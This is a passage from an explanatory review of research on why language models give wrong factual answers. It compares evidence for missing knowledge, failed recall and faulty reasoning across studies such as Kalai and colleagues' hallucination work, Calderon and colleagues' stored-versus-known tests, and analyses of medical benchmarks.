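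*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later, peer-reviewed version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

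"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, the model could be told to answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that is 80 percent sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. In general, a threshold of t goes with a penalty of t/(1 − t).

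Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When wrong answers carried a stated penalty of one point, the check raised all four models' scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

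Much of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, whether or not it is announced. With an unannounced penalty of one point, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the rules are announced, the check reportedly improves the score even without a penalty, but that condition used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The experiment shows which method a scoreboard would favour, but not that scoreboards caused these models to guess, although that is plausible.

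### Objections to the argument

The theorem covers errors of every kind, so it can't establish that missing knowledge causes most of them. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. V3's error arose because tokens obscure individual letters, not because it lacked a fact, and R1's written reasoning got around the problem. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model, list facts with no pattern as another source of errors, and don't estimate how common each is.

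Invented references are harder for this view to explain. A published book or article usually appears many times, on its author's web page, in publishers' catalogues and in other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate should be low and the theorem would predict few errors. Yet made-up references are among the most familiar hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store than a database. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but it means that models can get facts wrong even when those facts were well represented in their training text.

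Researchers also dispute how far the result extends. *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theorem, published in 2024, and notes that one form of it guarantees no minimum hallucination rate once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. With an added assumption about how regularly probability is spread over the facts, the guarantee no longer depends on the amount of text, and a calibrated model's hallucination rate again roughly equals the probability of meeting an unseen fact.

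On the proposed remedy, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test that doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer is therefore closer to ordinary use, where the model has to infer that a drug dose calls for more caution than a quiz question.

### Wu and colleagues' scores for knowledge and reasoning

The theory concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For medicine, the main evidence is *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues separately scored the knowledge and the reasoning in models' written answers and compared each score with accuracy.

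The researchers started with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and a second Qwen model, here called the R1 version, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. Each had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained both to imitate about 40,000 worked medical cases. They also put a copy of each through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries questions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They then tested all four resulting models on five medical benchmarks.

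GPT-4o split each model's reasoning into steps. For each step it extracted any medical claim and turned it into a question, looked up the answer in medical textbooks, and judged whether the claim agreed. The Knowledge Index (KI) is the share of steps that pass:

KI = (1/t) × Σ consistencyᵢ

Here t is the number of steps, and consistencyᵢ is 1 if step i agrees with the textbooks and 0 if it doesn't. If four out of five steps agree, the score is 0.8, which the paper's tables show as 80.

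Information Gain is meant to measure the reasoning. After each step, a separate copy of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B estimates how likely the correct answer now is. Wu and colleagues express this as perplexity, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. If the answer is a single token with a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, and at one-half it is 2. The score is the average fall per step:

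Information Gain = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

The intermediate terms in this sum cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The average is therefore the perplexity before the first step minus the perplexity after the last, divided by the number of steps. It doesn't show which steps helped, and it is lower when the same reduction in perplexity takes more steps. Reasoning that takes perplexity from 4 to 2 scores 1 with two steps and 0.5 with four. Wu and colleagues report that imitation training cut Information Gain by more than a third and conclude that the training harms reasoning, but longer answers would produce the same drop.

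Their main finding is that accuracy tracked knowledge more closely than reasoning on four of the five benchmarks. For PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, they report a correlation of 0.897 between accuracy and knowledge and 0.465 between accuracy and Information Gain. The scores in their own results table give lower figures, 0.79 and 0.35, though the ranking is the same. Calculated from that table, the correlations are:

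| Benchmark | Type of question | Accuracy and knowledge | Accuracy and Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PubMedQA | Research findings | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | Ten answer options | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| MedXpertQA | Expert level | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The exception is MedXpertQA, the benchmark with by far the lowest accuracy.

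The comparison between the two starting models also supports this view. After the same imitation training, the base version averaged 52.8 percent accuracy and the R1 version 38.1 percent. Adding reinforcement learning raised the base version to 60.0 percent and lowered the R1 version to 31.5 percent. Training in mathematical reasoning evidently didn't carry over to medicine, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to gaps in medical knowledge.

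### How much those correlations show

Each correlation is based on only four models, so it would have to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The PubMedQA correlations could therefore be due to chance. The models also fall into two pairs, because both versions built on the base model did better than both built on the R1 version. Anything else that differed between the pairs would also correlate with accuracy.

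The pattern is much weaker within a pair. Reinforcement learning raised the base version's average accuracy by 7.2 points, but its Knowledge Index rose by only 0.8 points and its Information Gain barely changed. On PubMedQA, its accuracy rose from 71.2 to 78.4 percent while its Knowledge Index fell from 59.7 to 55.0. PubMedQA is also an odd test of medical knowledge, since each question comes with the abstract of a relevant paper.

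The Knowledge Index also measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it has stored. In one example, a model had to say which chemotherapy drug had damaged a patient's hearing and how the drug works. After imitation training alone, it chose carboplatin and described the mechanism wrongly, but after reinforcement learning it correctly chose cisplatin. Wu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning adds little new knowledge and mainly steers the model away from lines of reasoning that contain false claims. If the Knowledge Index can rise without the model learning new facts, some of the low scores must reflect failures to recall facts the model already had.

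The Knowledge Index doesn't count facts that a model never mentions. In another of the paper's examples, the R1 version recommended fluorometholone, a steroid, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. Every medical claim in its reasoning was correct, so the omission that led to the wrong answer would not lower its score.

Every stage of the knowledge score used GPT-4o, so a mistake in splitting the text, finding the textbook passage or comparing the two would change the result. The reasoning score depends on how much each step raises the probability that a small untrained model gives to the right answer, and Wu and colleagues note that a step can raise this probability while relying on a false claim. They also acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models from one family. Small models store less knowledge, so missing knowledge probably accounts for more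 of their errors than it would in a current frontier model.

This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Jullien and colleagues, whose models were mostly much larger. The tasks also differed. Wu and colleagues checked facts that the models had to supply themselves, which is harder than confirming them.

### Current models on short factual questions

Benchmarks of short factual questions test stored knowledge more directly, because they need little reasoning and the models answer without search. They also let researchers separate wrong answers from refusals.

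AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67.

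The accuracy and net scores that Artificial Analysis published at different times in 2026 allow a rough breakdown:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 (harder) | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The share of wrong answers has dropped by about two-thirds, mostly because the newer models know more. Longer reasoning adds little at this level. Claude Fable 5.2 got 77, 78 and 79 percent right at its three highest effort settings, as the missing-knowledge view predicts.

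When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks a full answer, though, it gives a wrong one about 57 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4 percent, so developers can evidently train frontier models to detect most gaps in their knowledge. But a low rate doesn't show that a model has much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1 percent, and the easiest way for a small model to reach that rate is to decline most questions.

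A plain accuracy score can understate what a model knows if the model often declines to answer. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own tests on *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions that Google cleaned up from SimpleQA. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026 Epoch AI therefore began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and refusals fell to under 1 percent on average across the models it retested. This makes accuracy a better measure of stored knowledge, but the test no longer measures whether a model would admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues recommend telling models how their answers will be scored, and Epoch AI's instruction does this with the penalty for mistakes set to zero.

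Claude Mythos Preview was one of the strongest models of spring 2026, and Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations that April. It got only 70.2 percent of the same questions right, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces charts from Anthropic's report on the model. This result overstates how often people meet gaps in a model's knowledge, because the original question writers chose questions that were hard for GPT-4.

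A model that knows more isn't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5.

### What the view predicts

If missing knowledge causes most errors, models should be wrong more often about rare facts than common ones. A model should almost never get the 30-day limit for federal civil appeals wrong, because many textbooks and judgments repeat it, but it should often be wrong about a filing rule that one county court posted once. The contrast between national capitals and obscure birthdays fits this prediction, but invented references don't. A higher error rate on rare facts wouldn't by itself prove that the facts are missing, because Calderon and colleagues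 found that models often store rare facts but fail to recall them.

If this view is right, supplying the missing fact should also remove the error, whether the fact comes from a user or a search. Kalai and colleagues write that search reduces hallucinations but may not help a model that miscounts letters. They add that a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing.

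## The view that models store the facts but fail to recall them

A third group of researchers thinks large models have stored most of the facts people ask about but often fail to produce them. The most detailed case for this view comes from Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, who in 2026 tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### One fact, ten questions

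One of their examples is the fact that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers would give it the source passage, cut off just before the club's name, and ask it to continue. A second test keeps the passage but ends with a question about where the band first played. Neither test allows written reasoning, because that might let the model work out the answer from other facts.

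Four more questions are asked without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played, once in words close to the source and once in everyday language. The other two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each of these four questions also has a multiple-choice version with three plausible wrong answers, which brings the total to ten.

Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. The score for a question is

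g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague answers and refusals don't count. A model with six correct answers and two incorrect ones scores 0.75, and it passes with any score above 0.5. One pass with the passage is enough for a fact to count as stored, but the model must pass all four open questions to count as knowing it.

The researchers ask those four questions with and without written reasoning, which sorts the facts into five profiles. These are the percentages for four of the models:

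| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure (a knowledge gap) | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with written reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without written reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
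| Inference without encoding | No | Only with written reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, had stored 98 and 95 percent of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall about 26 and 34 percent of all the facts despite having stored them (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33 percent). With written reasoning, both models recalled more than half of these facts, and every model trained to reason recalled between 40 and 65 percent of the facts it had stored but otherwise failed to recall.

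Small models fit the missing-knowledge view much better. Gemma 3 1B had not stored most of the facts. In the 12-billion-parameter version, missing facts and recall failures were about equally common, and in the 27-billion version recall failures were more common. This may explain why the study's results differ from Wu and colleagues', which came from 7-billion-parameter models. But newer models don't always recall more. GPT-4.1 directly recalled 66 percent of the facts, slightly more than GPT-5 did without reasoning.

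Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63 percent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones.

### The reversal curse

A model may correctly state where Oasis first played but be unable to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse, after *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). According to the follow-up study *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

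The usual explanation is that a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A sentence that names Oasis and then the Boardwalk trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by showing that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a test where Llama scored 0. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues add in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

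Calderon and colleagues found a milder version in current-style models. GPT-5 directly recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74 percent when it was reversed. In the multiple-choice versions, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. The researchers conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

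That doesn't quite follow, because a model given "Oasis" as one of four options can check where each band first played, which uses only the link it learned, from band to club. The failure still counts as a recall failure, since the fact is in the model, but the model may have no link from the club to the band that better prompting could bring out.

Reversed questions are common in medicine. Reference works typically name a drug and then list its side effects, while a doctor often starts with a side effect and wants to know which drug caused it. One example is the question in Wu and colleagues' study about which chemotherapy drug had damaged a patient's hearing.

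### How much of the result comes from the scoring

The rules make it easy for a fact to count as stored, since the model gets a passage of about 100 words as a cue, but hard for it to count as known. Calderon and colleagues argue that a single success shows the fact is there, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks. But any model that answers somewhat inconsistently would show a gap between the facts counted as stored and those counted as known.

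By their figures, GPT-5 without written reasoning failed at least one of the four questions for 35 percent of the facts it had stored. If only the two forward questions counted, the figure would be 17 percent, so the reversed questions account for about half of the recall failures. The remaining failures would still be more than three times as common as facts GPT-5 hadn't stored.

With written reasoning, GPT-5's recall rose by about 12 points on the forward questions, which run in the familiar direction, but it still failed to recall roughly 5 percent of the facts it had stored. It had failed to store about 5 percent of all the facts, so under these conditions recall failures and knowledge gaps were about equally common. The claim that recall is the main problem holds best for models that answer immediately or face reversed questions.

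None of the checks the researchers reported required a model to pass both storage tests, though they do address other doubts. With the pass mark raised as high as 0.99, the frontier models still counted as storing nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so the requirement to pass both wordings probably matters little. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2 percent of 4,160 answers.

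The passage might also help a model guess. Gemma 3 1B passed a storage test for only 14 percent of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a frontier model can guess better, so the 95 or 98 percent of facts counted as stored may include some that it inferred from the passage.

### Drug doses and local court rules

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. They chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritise it in training, which makes it one of the least likely places to find gaps in a model's knowledge. They also left out facts that change over time.

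The standard adult dose of a common drug probably resembles these facts, but the right dose for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses probably doesn't. A county court's filing rule probably doesn't either, and the court may have changed it since the model was trained. Even the "rare" facts in the Wikipedia study come from encyclopedia pages, so the study doesn't test the facts in Kalai and colleagues' theory, which appear only once in the training text.

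The researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to other sources. Their automated method could be applied to drug labels or court rules, but they tested no medical or legal collection. The 95 to 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many local court rules a model has stored.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

Other researchers use a stricter test of what a model knows and find far fewer errors of this kind. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, asking each question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was wrong all six times, and they set aside the few questions with mixed results. They then asked the known questions again with a different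 prompt.

When the new prompt included an instruction to be truthful, the models got 4 to 12 percent of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal and now named the Arctic fox. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because the new prompt also contained one solved example instead of three. When the researchers put three wrong answers to other questions in the prompt, the error rate rose to between 11 and 24 percent.

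Errors despite knowledge are much rarer than gaps in knowledge. On one of the two question sets, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31 percent of the questions wrong all six times and 66 percent correctly all six times. Under the truthful prompt, it gave wrong answers to about 5 percent of the known questions, or 3.5 percent of all questions. By this measure, missing knowledge was nearly nine times as common as error despite knowledge.

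The disagreement with Calderon and colleagues comes partly from the size of the models and partly from the definitions. Suppose a model can complete the passage about Oasis but fails all six times when asked where the band first played. Simhi and colleagues would record a knowledge gap, whereas Calderon and colleagues would record a recall failure. The share of errors attributed to recall failure therefore depends heavily on how hard researchers try to elicit a fact before they classify it as missing.

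Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of error respond to different remedies by adding a sentence that asked for factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3 percent of those on unknown questions.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct intervention called steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it answers. They averaged these numbers over correct answers and over wrong ones, then added the difference between the two averages when the model answered new questions. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only if the model has stored the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors where the model had stored the answer and 5 to 7 percent of the others.

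Both results fit the distinction, but the way the questions were sorted makes some difference between the groups almost inevitable. A question counted as an error on a known fact only if a small change to the prompt had already changed the answer. Another change might easily change it back, whatever caused the error.

Checking a model's certainty doesn't reliably catch these errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt, even when they otherwise answer the question correctly every time. They single out medicine and law as areas where people often treat certainty as a sign of reliability.

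### Correct answers that never appear

A model may encode a fact internally even if the fact never appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model process a question together with a possible answer, then used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer was correct.

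The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The published example has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's own probabilities put three of those pairs in the right order, for a K of 0.375, while the probe got all eight right, for a K of 1.

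Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best method based on the model's output. The difference ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 7.2 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

However, the probe only judges answers the researchers supply, and it may do so using something weaker than a stored fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on a strong association. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, so a model may wrongly state that he was born there. In Llama 3 8B, the internal states behind such errors looked much like those behind correct answers, and the tested detection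 methods did little or no better than chance.

This criticism applies less to Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe had to rank the correct answer above plausible wrong ones such as BMW. But a probe could still rank a book's real author first because the two names often appear together, even if the model hasn't stored who wrote the book. All three models were also small, so the 7.2 percent figure may not apply to frontier models.

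### Why written reasoning helps with simple facts

Recalling a simple fact, such as the name of a club, takes no deduction, so it isn't obvious why written reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied whether it does in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. On two sets of 1,000 factual questions, reasoning made each model more likely to find the correct answer at least once in 100 attempts. It helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

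The extra text may help by giving the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other set. A single "Let me think." helped less, so length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, however, accuracy fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

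Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent in a separate comparison. Meaningless filler therefore seems to produce most of the improvement on a single attempt, though it fell short of ordinary reasoning when the model had many attempts.

The content of the reasoning also helps. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model again named Birendra. When given meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across the two question sets, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

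A model can also state false facts while reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, answers were correct 41 percent of the time when the reasoning contained only correct facts, and 26 percent of the time when it contained at least one false fact. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

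### Where recall ends and reasoning begins

Written reasoning might help a model answer the Oasis question in several ways. It might make the answers more varied, so that one is right by luck. It might let the model infer that a band formed in Manchester probably started at a Manchester club known for new acts. Or it might help the model recall the fact.

Calderon and colleagues reject luck as the main explanation because models trained to reason became more consistent in their correct answers, though the Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became less consistent. Reasoning also let models produce 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. This gap suggests that reasoning helps models recall answers rather than infer them, since a model can infer an answer it hasn't stored.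 But the researchers acknowledge that a model that never stored where Oasis first played may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

The question about the king of Nepal is a borderline case between reasoning and recall, because a model that lists the kings has to count them as well as remember them. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the written facts imply the answer. If a model writes that the limit is 30 days and that the court entered judgment on 3 March, those facts imply a deadline of 2 April, so working it out is reasoning. The names of nine kings don't imply the name of the tenth, so the list must have helped the model recall it.

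By this test, much of what models write before answering factual questions isn't reasoning in the ordinary sense. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the right text for recall is whatever helps the model produce the fact, even if it makes no sense to a reader. The study also found that, by default, reasoning models don't generate such text as well as they could, and that further training improves this.

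When written reasoning fixes an error, the model may have originally failed at either recall or inference. Some of the improvement that Kim and colleagues saw with written reasoning may therefore have come from better recall of medical facts rather than better inference.

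## Whether the cause of an error can be identified

Each of these views depends on sorting questions or errors by cause, which may not be reliable. Researchers disagree about which questions require reasoning and about what went wrong in a given answer. Some errors come from neither missing knowledge nor poor reasoning. Many studies also infer the cause from a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

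### Which questions require reasoning

Labelling questions by what they require is easier than diagnosing errors. If models do worse on questions that require reasoning than on those that ask for a single fact, poor reasoning would seem to be their main weakness. To make this comparison, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, labelled the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks. One of these, MedXpertQA, already labels its questions "reasoning" or "knowledge", so they used it to train a small language model, PubMedBERT, to label the questions in the other ten. Across all 11, only 32.8 percent of the questions were labelled reasoning-heavy, meaning that they require several steps of clinical reasoning, a synthesis of findings or a diagnostic judgment. The rest mainly require recalling one fact or concept.

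The labels are far from certain. On 100 test questions, half of each kind, the classifier matched MedXpertQA's labels 81 percent of the time and medically trained annotators matched them 79 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. A formula that used only each question's word count scored 72 percent, so the classifier may have learned largely to tell long questions from short ones.

The 32.8 percent figure is also imprecise. Medical experts labelled 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 that the classifier had labelled reasoning-heavy and 50 that it had labelled knowledge-heavy, and they disagreed with it on 15. By the experts' standard, the share would be about 23 percent if the classifier had labelled all 15 reasoning-heavy, and about 53 percent if it had labelled them all knowledge-heavy. The classifier also labelled a question reasoning-heavy only if it gave that label a probability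 of at least 75 percent, and a lower threshold would have produced a higher share.

Some published examples show why people disagree. One question that Thapa and colleagues present as knowledge-heavy describes a four-year-old boy with Klippel-Feil syndrome, in which some of the neck vertebrae are fused. His left shoulder blade has sat too high since birth, and the task is to identify the shoulder movement likely to be most limited. Answering seems to require recognising the raised shoulder blade as a known deformity and then recalling or working out that it makes it hard to lift the arm sideways.

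One question presented as reasoning-heavy describes a mechanic who suddenly becomes breathless while repairing a neighbour's plough tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are narrow. A doctor who has learned the signs of pesticide poisoning may recognise them at once and name the antidote, while one who never learned them can't work out the answer by reasoning. Whether a question requires reasoning therefore depends partly on what the person or model answering it has already learned.

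Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 68.9 percent on them and 77.0 percent on the knowledge-heavy ones, while GPT-4o scored 58.5 and 73.0 percent. The extra errors may not be reasoning failures, because a question that needs several reasoning steps usually also needs several facts. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of knowing any given fact and never reasons badly. It will get 90 percent of one-fact questions right but only 73 percent of three-fact questions, even though every error comes from a missing fact.

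The reasoning-heavy questions may also be harder in other ways. About three-quarters of MedXpertQA's questions are labeled "reasoning", and MedXpertQA was by far the hardest of the five benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used to calculate their Knowledge Index. When all 11 benchmarks are pooled, comparing reasoning-heavy questions with the rest therefore partly means comparing a hard exam with easier ones.

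One result suggests that labeling questions as knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy separates recall from reasoning poorly. When Thapa and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on the knowledge-heavy questions but only 4.7 on the reasoning-heavy ones. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps models recall simple facts. To show that errors on the reasoning-heavy questions are reasoning failures, researchers would need to pair each question with tests of whether the model knows the facts required to answer it.

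### Sorting one model's errors

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave OpenAI's o1 the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set, which follow the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model got 63 wrong, and the researchers looked up each of those questions on the website it came from.

Fourteen of the questions depend on a figure that the benchmark had left out. One asks for the cause of an abnormal pressure-volume loop, a graph of the heart's pumping, but doesn't include the graph. Another 12 questions were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. One of these describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the underlying cause. The editors later added that the infant's muscles went into spasm during a blood pressure reading, which points to a missing piece of chromosome 22 rather than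 the mother's drinking.

These 26 questions account for 41 percent of o1's errors. As in the appeal where the client left out the date of the judgment, the model lacked information it needed, and medical training could not have supplied it. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out the problem in any of the 26, while GPT-5.2 Pro did so in six. Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong, so an unknown number of the questions it got right may also be flawed.

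They sorted the remaining 37 errors into four categories: information synthesis, therapeutic decisions, diagnostic reasoning and foundational principles. There is no category for missing knowledge. But a missing fact could explain many of the errors in the subcategories:

| Liu and colleagues' label | Errors by o1 | Example | Could a fact be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged the importance of a finding | 11 | Stressed asbestos exposure over weight loss and heavy smoking | Less likely |
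| Misapplied guidelines | 4 | Chose the wrong first-line drug for a fungal infection | Yes |
| Misunderstood how a drug works | 3 | Confused a decongestant with a drug used for asthma | Yes |
| Misunderstood statistics | 2 | Confused two kinds of bias in studies | Yes |
| Failed to use a disease mechanism | 5 | Didn't link low-set ears and a receding jaw to Potter sequence | Possibly |
| Departed from the diagnostic protocol | 4 | Gave a blood thinner when the next step was another scan | Possibly |
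| Misapplied ethical rules | 4 | Went to court before contacting the next of kin | Possibly |
| Weighed risks and benefits badly | 3 | Underestimated the bleeding risk of clot-dissolving drugs | Less likely |
| Settled on an answer too early | 1 | Skipped a test that would have clarified the cause | Less likely |

The rows marked "yes" contain 9 of the 37 errors, or about a quarter. Adding the rows marked "possibly" brings the total to 22, or about 60 percent. Someone could therefore use the same 37 errors to argue either that nearly all of o1's mistakes were failures of reasoning or that most came from missing knowledge. The labels show where in a doctor's work each error occurred, which helps in deciding what to check but doesn't identify the cause.

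For one question, the labels can't settle whether o1 lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. Answering it required recognising that the patient lacked an antibody called IgA, that people with this deficiency often have coeliac disease, and that coeliac disease can cause a shortage of vitamin E, which leads to anaemia and poor coordination. o1 identified IgA deficiency as a possibility and linked the anaemia and poor coordination to a lack of vitamin E, but never connected the two deficiencies. It may have lacked the link to coeliac disease, stored the link but failed to recall it, or had every link but failed to combine them. Its written reasoning could look the same in all three cases. Asking o1 separately about IgA deficiency and coeliac disease would have helped distinguish them, but Liu and colleagues coded only the reasoning.

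They also tried to improve a model's answers by steering it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the numbers in one of the model's layers into many features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. As the model answered, they amplified the features that had been most active around words typical of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 56.8 to 59.7 percent on MedQA and from 70.8 to 73.9 percent on PubMedQA. A smaller gain on a third benchmark could have been chance.

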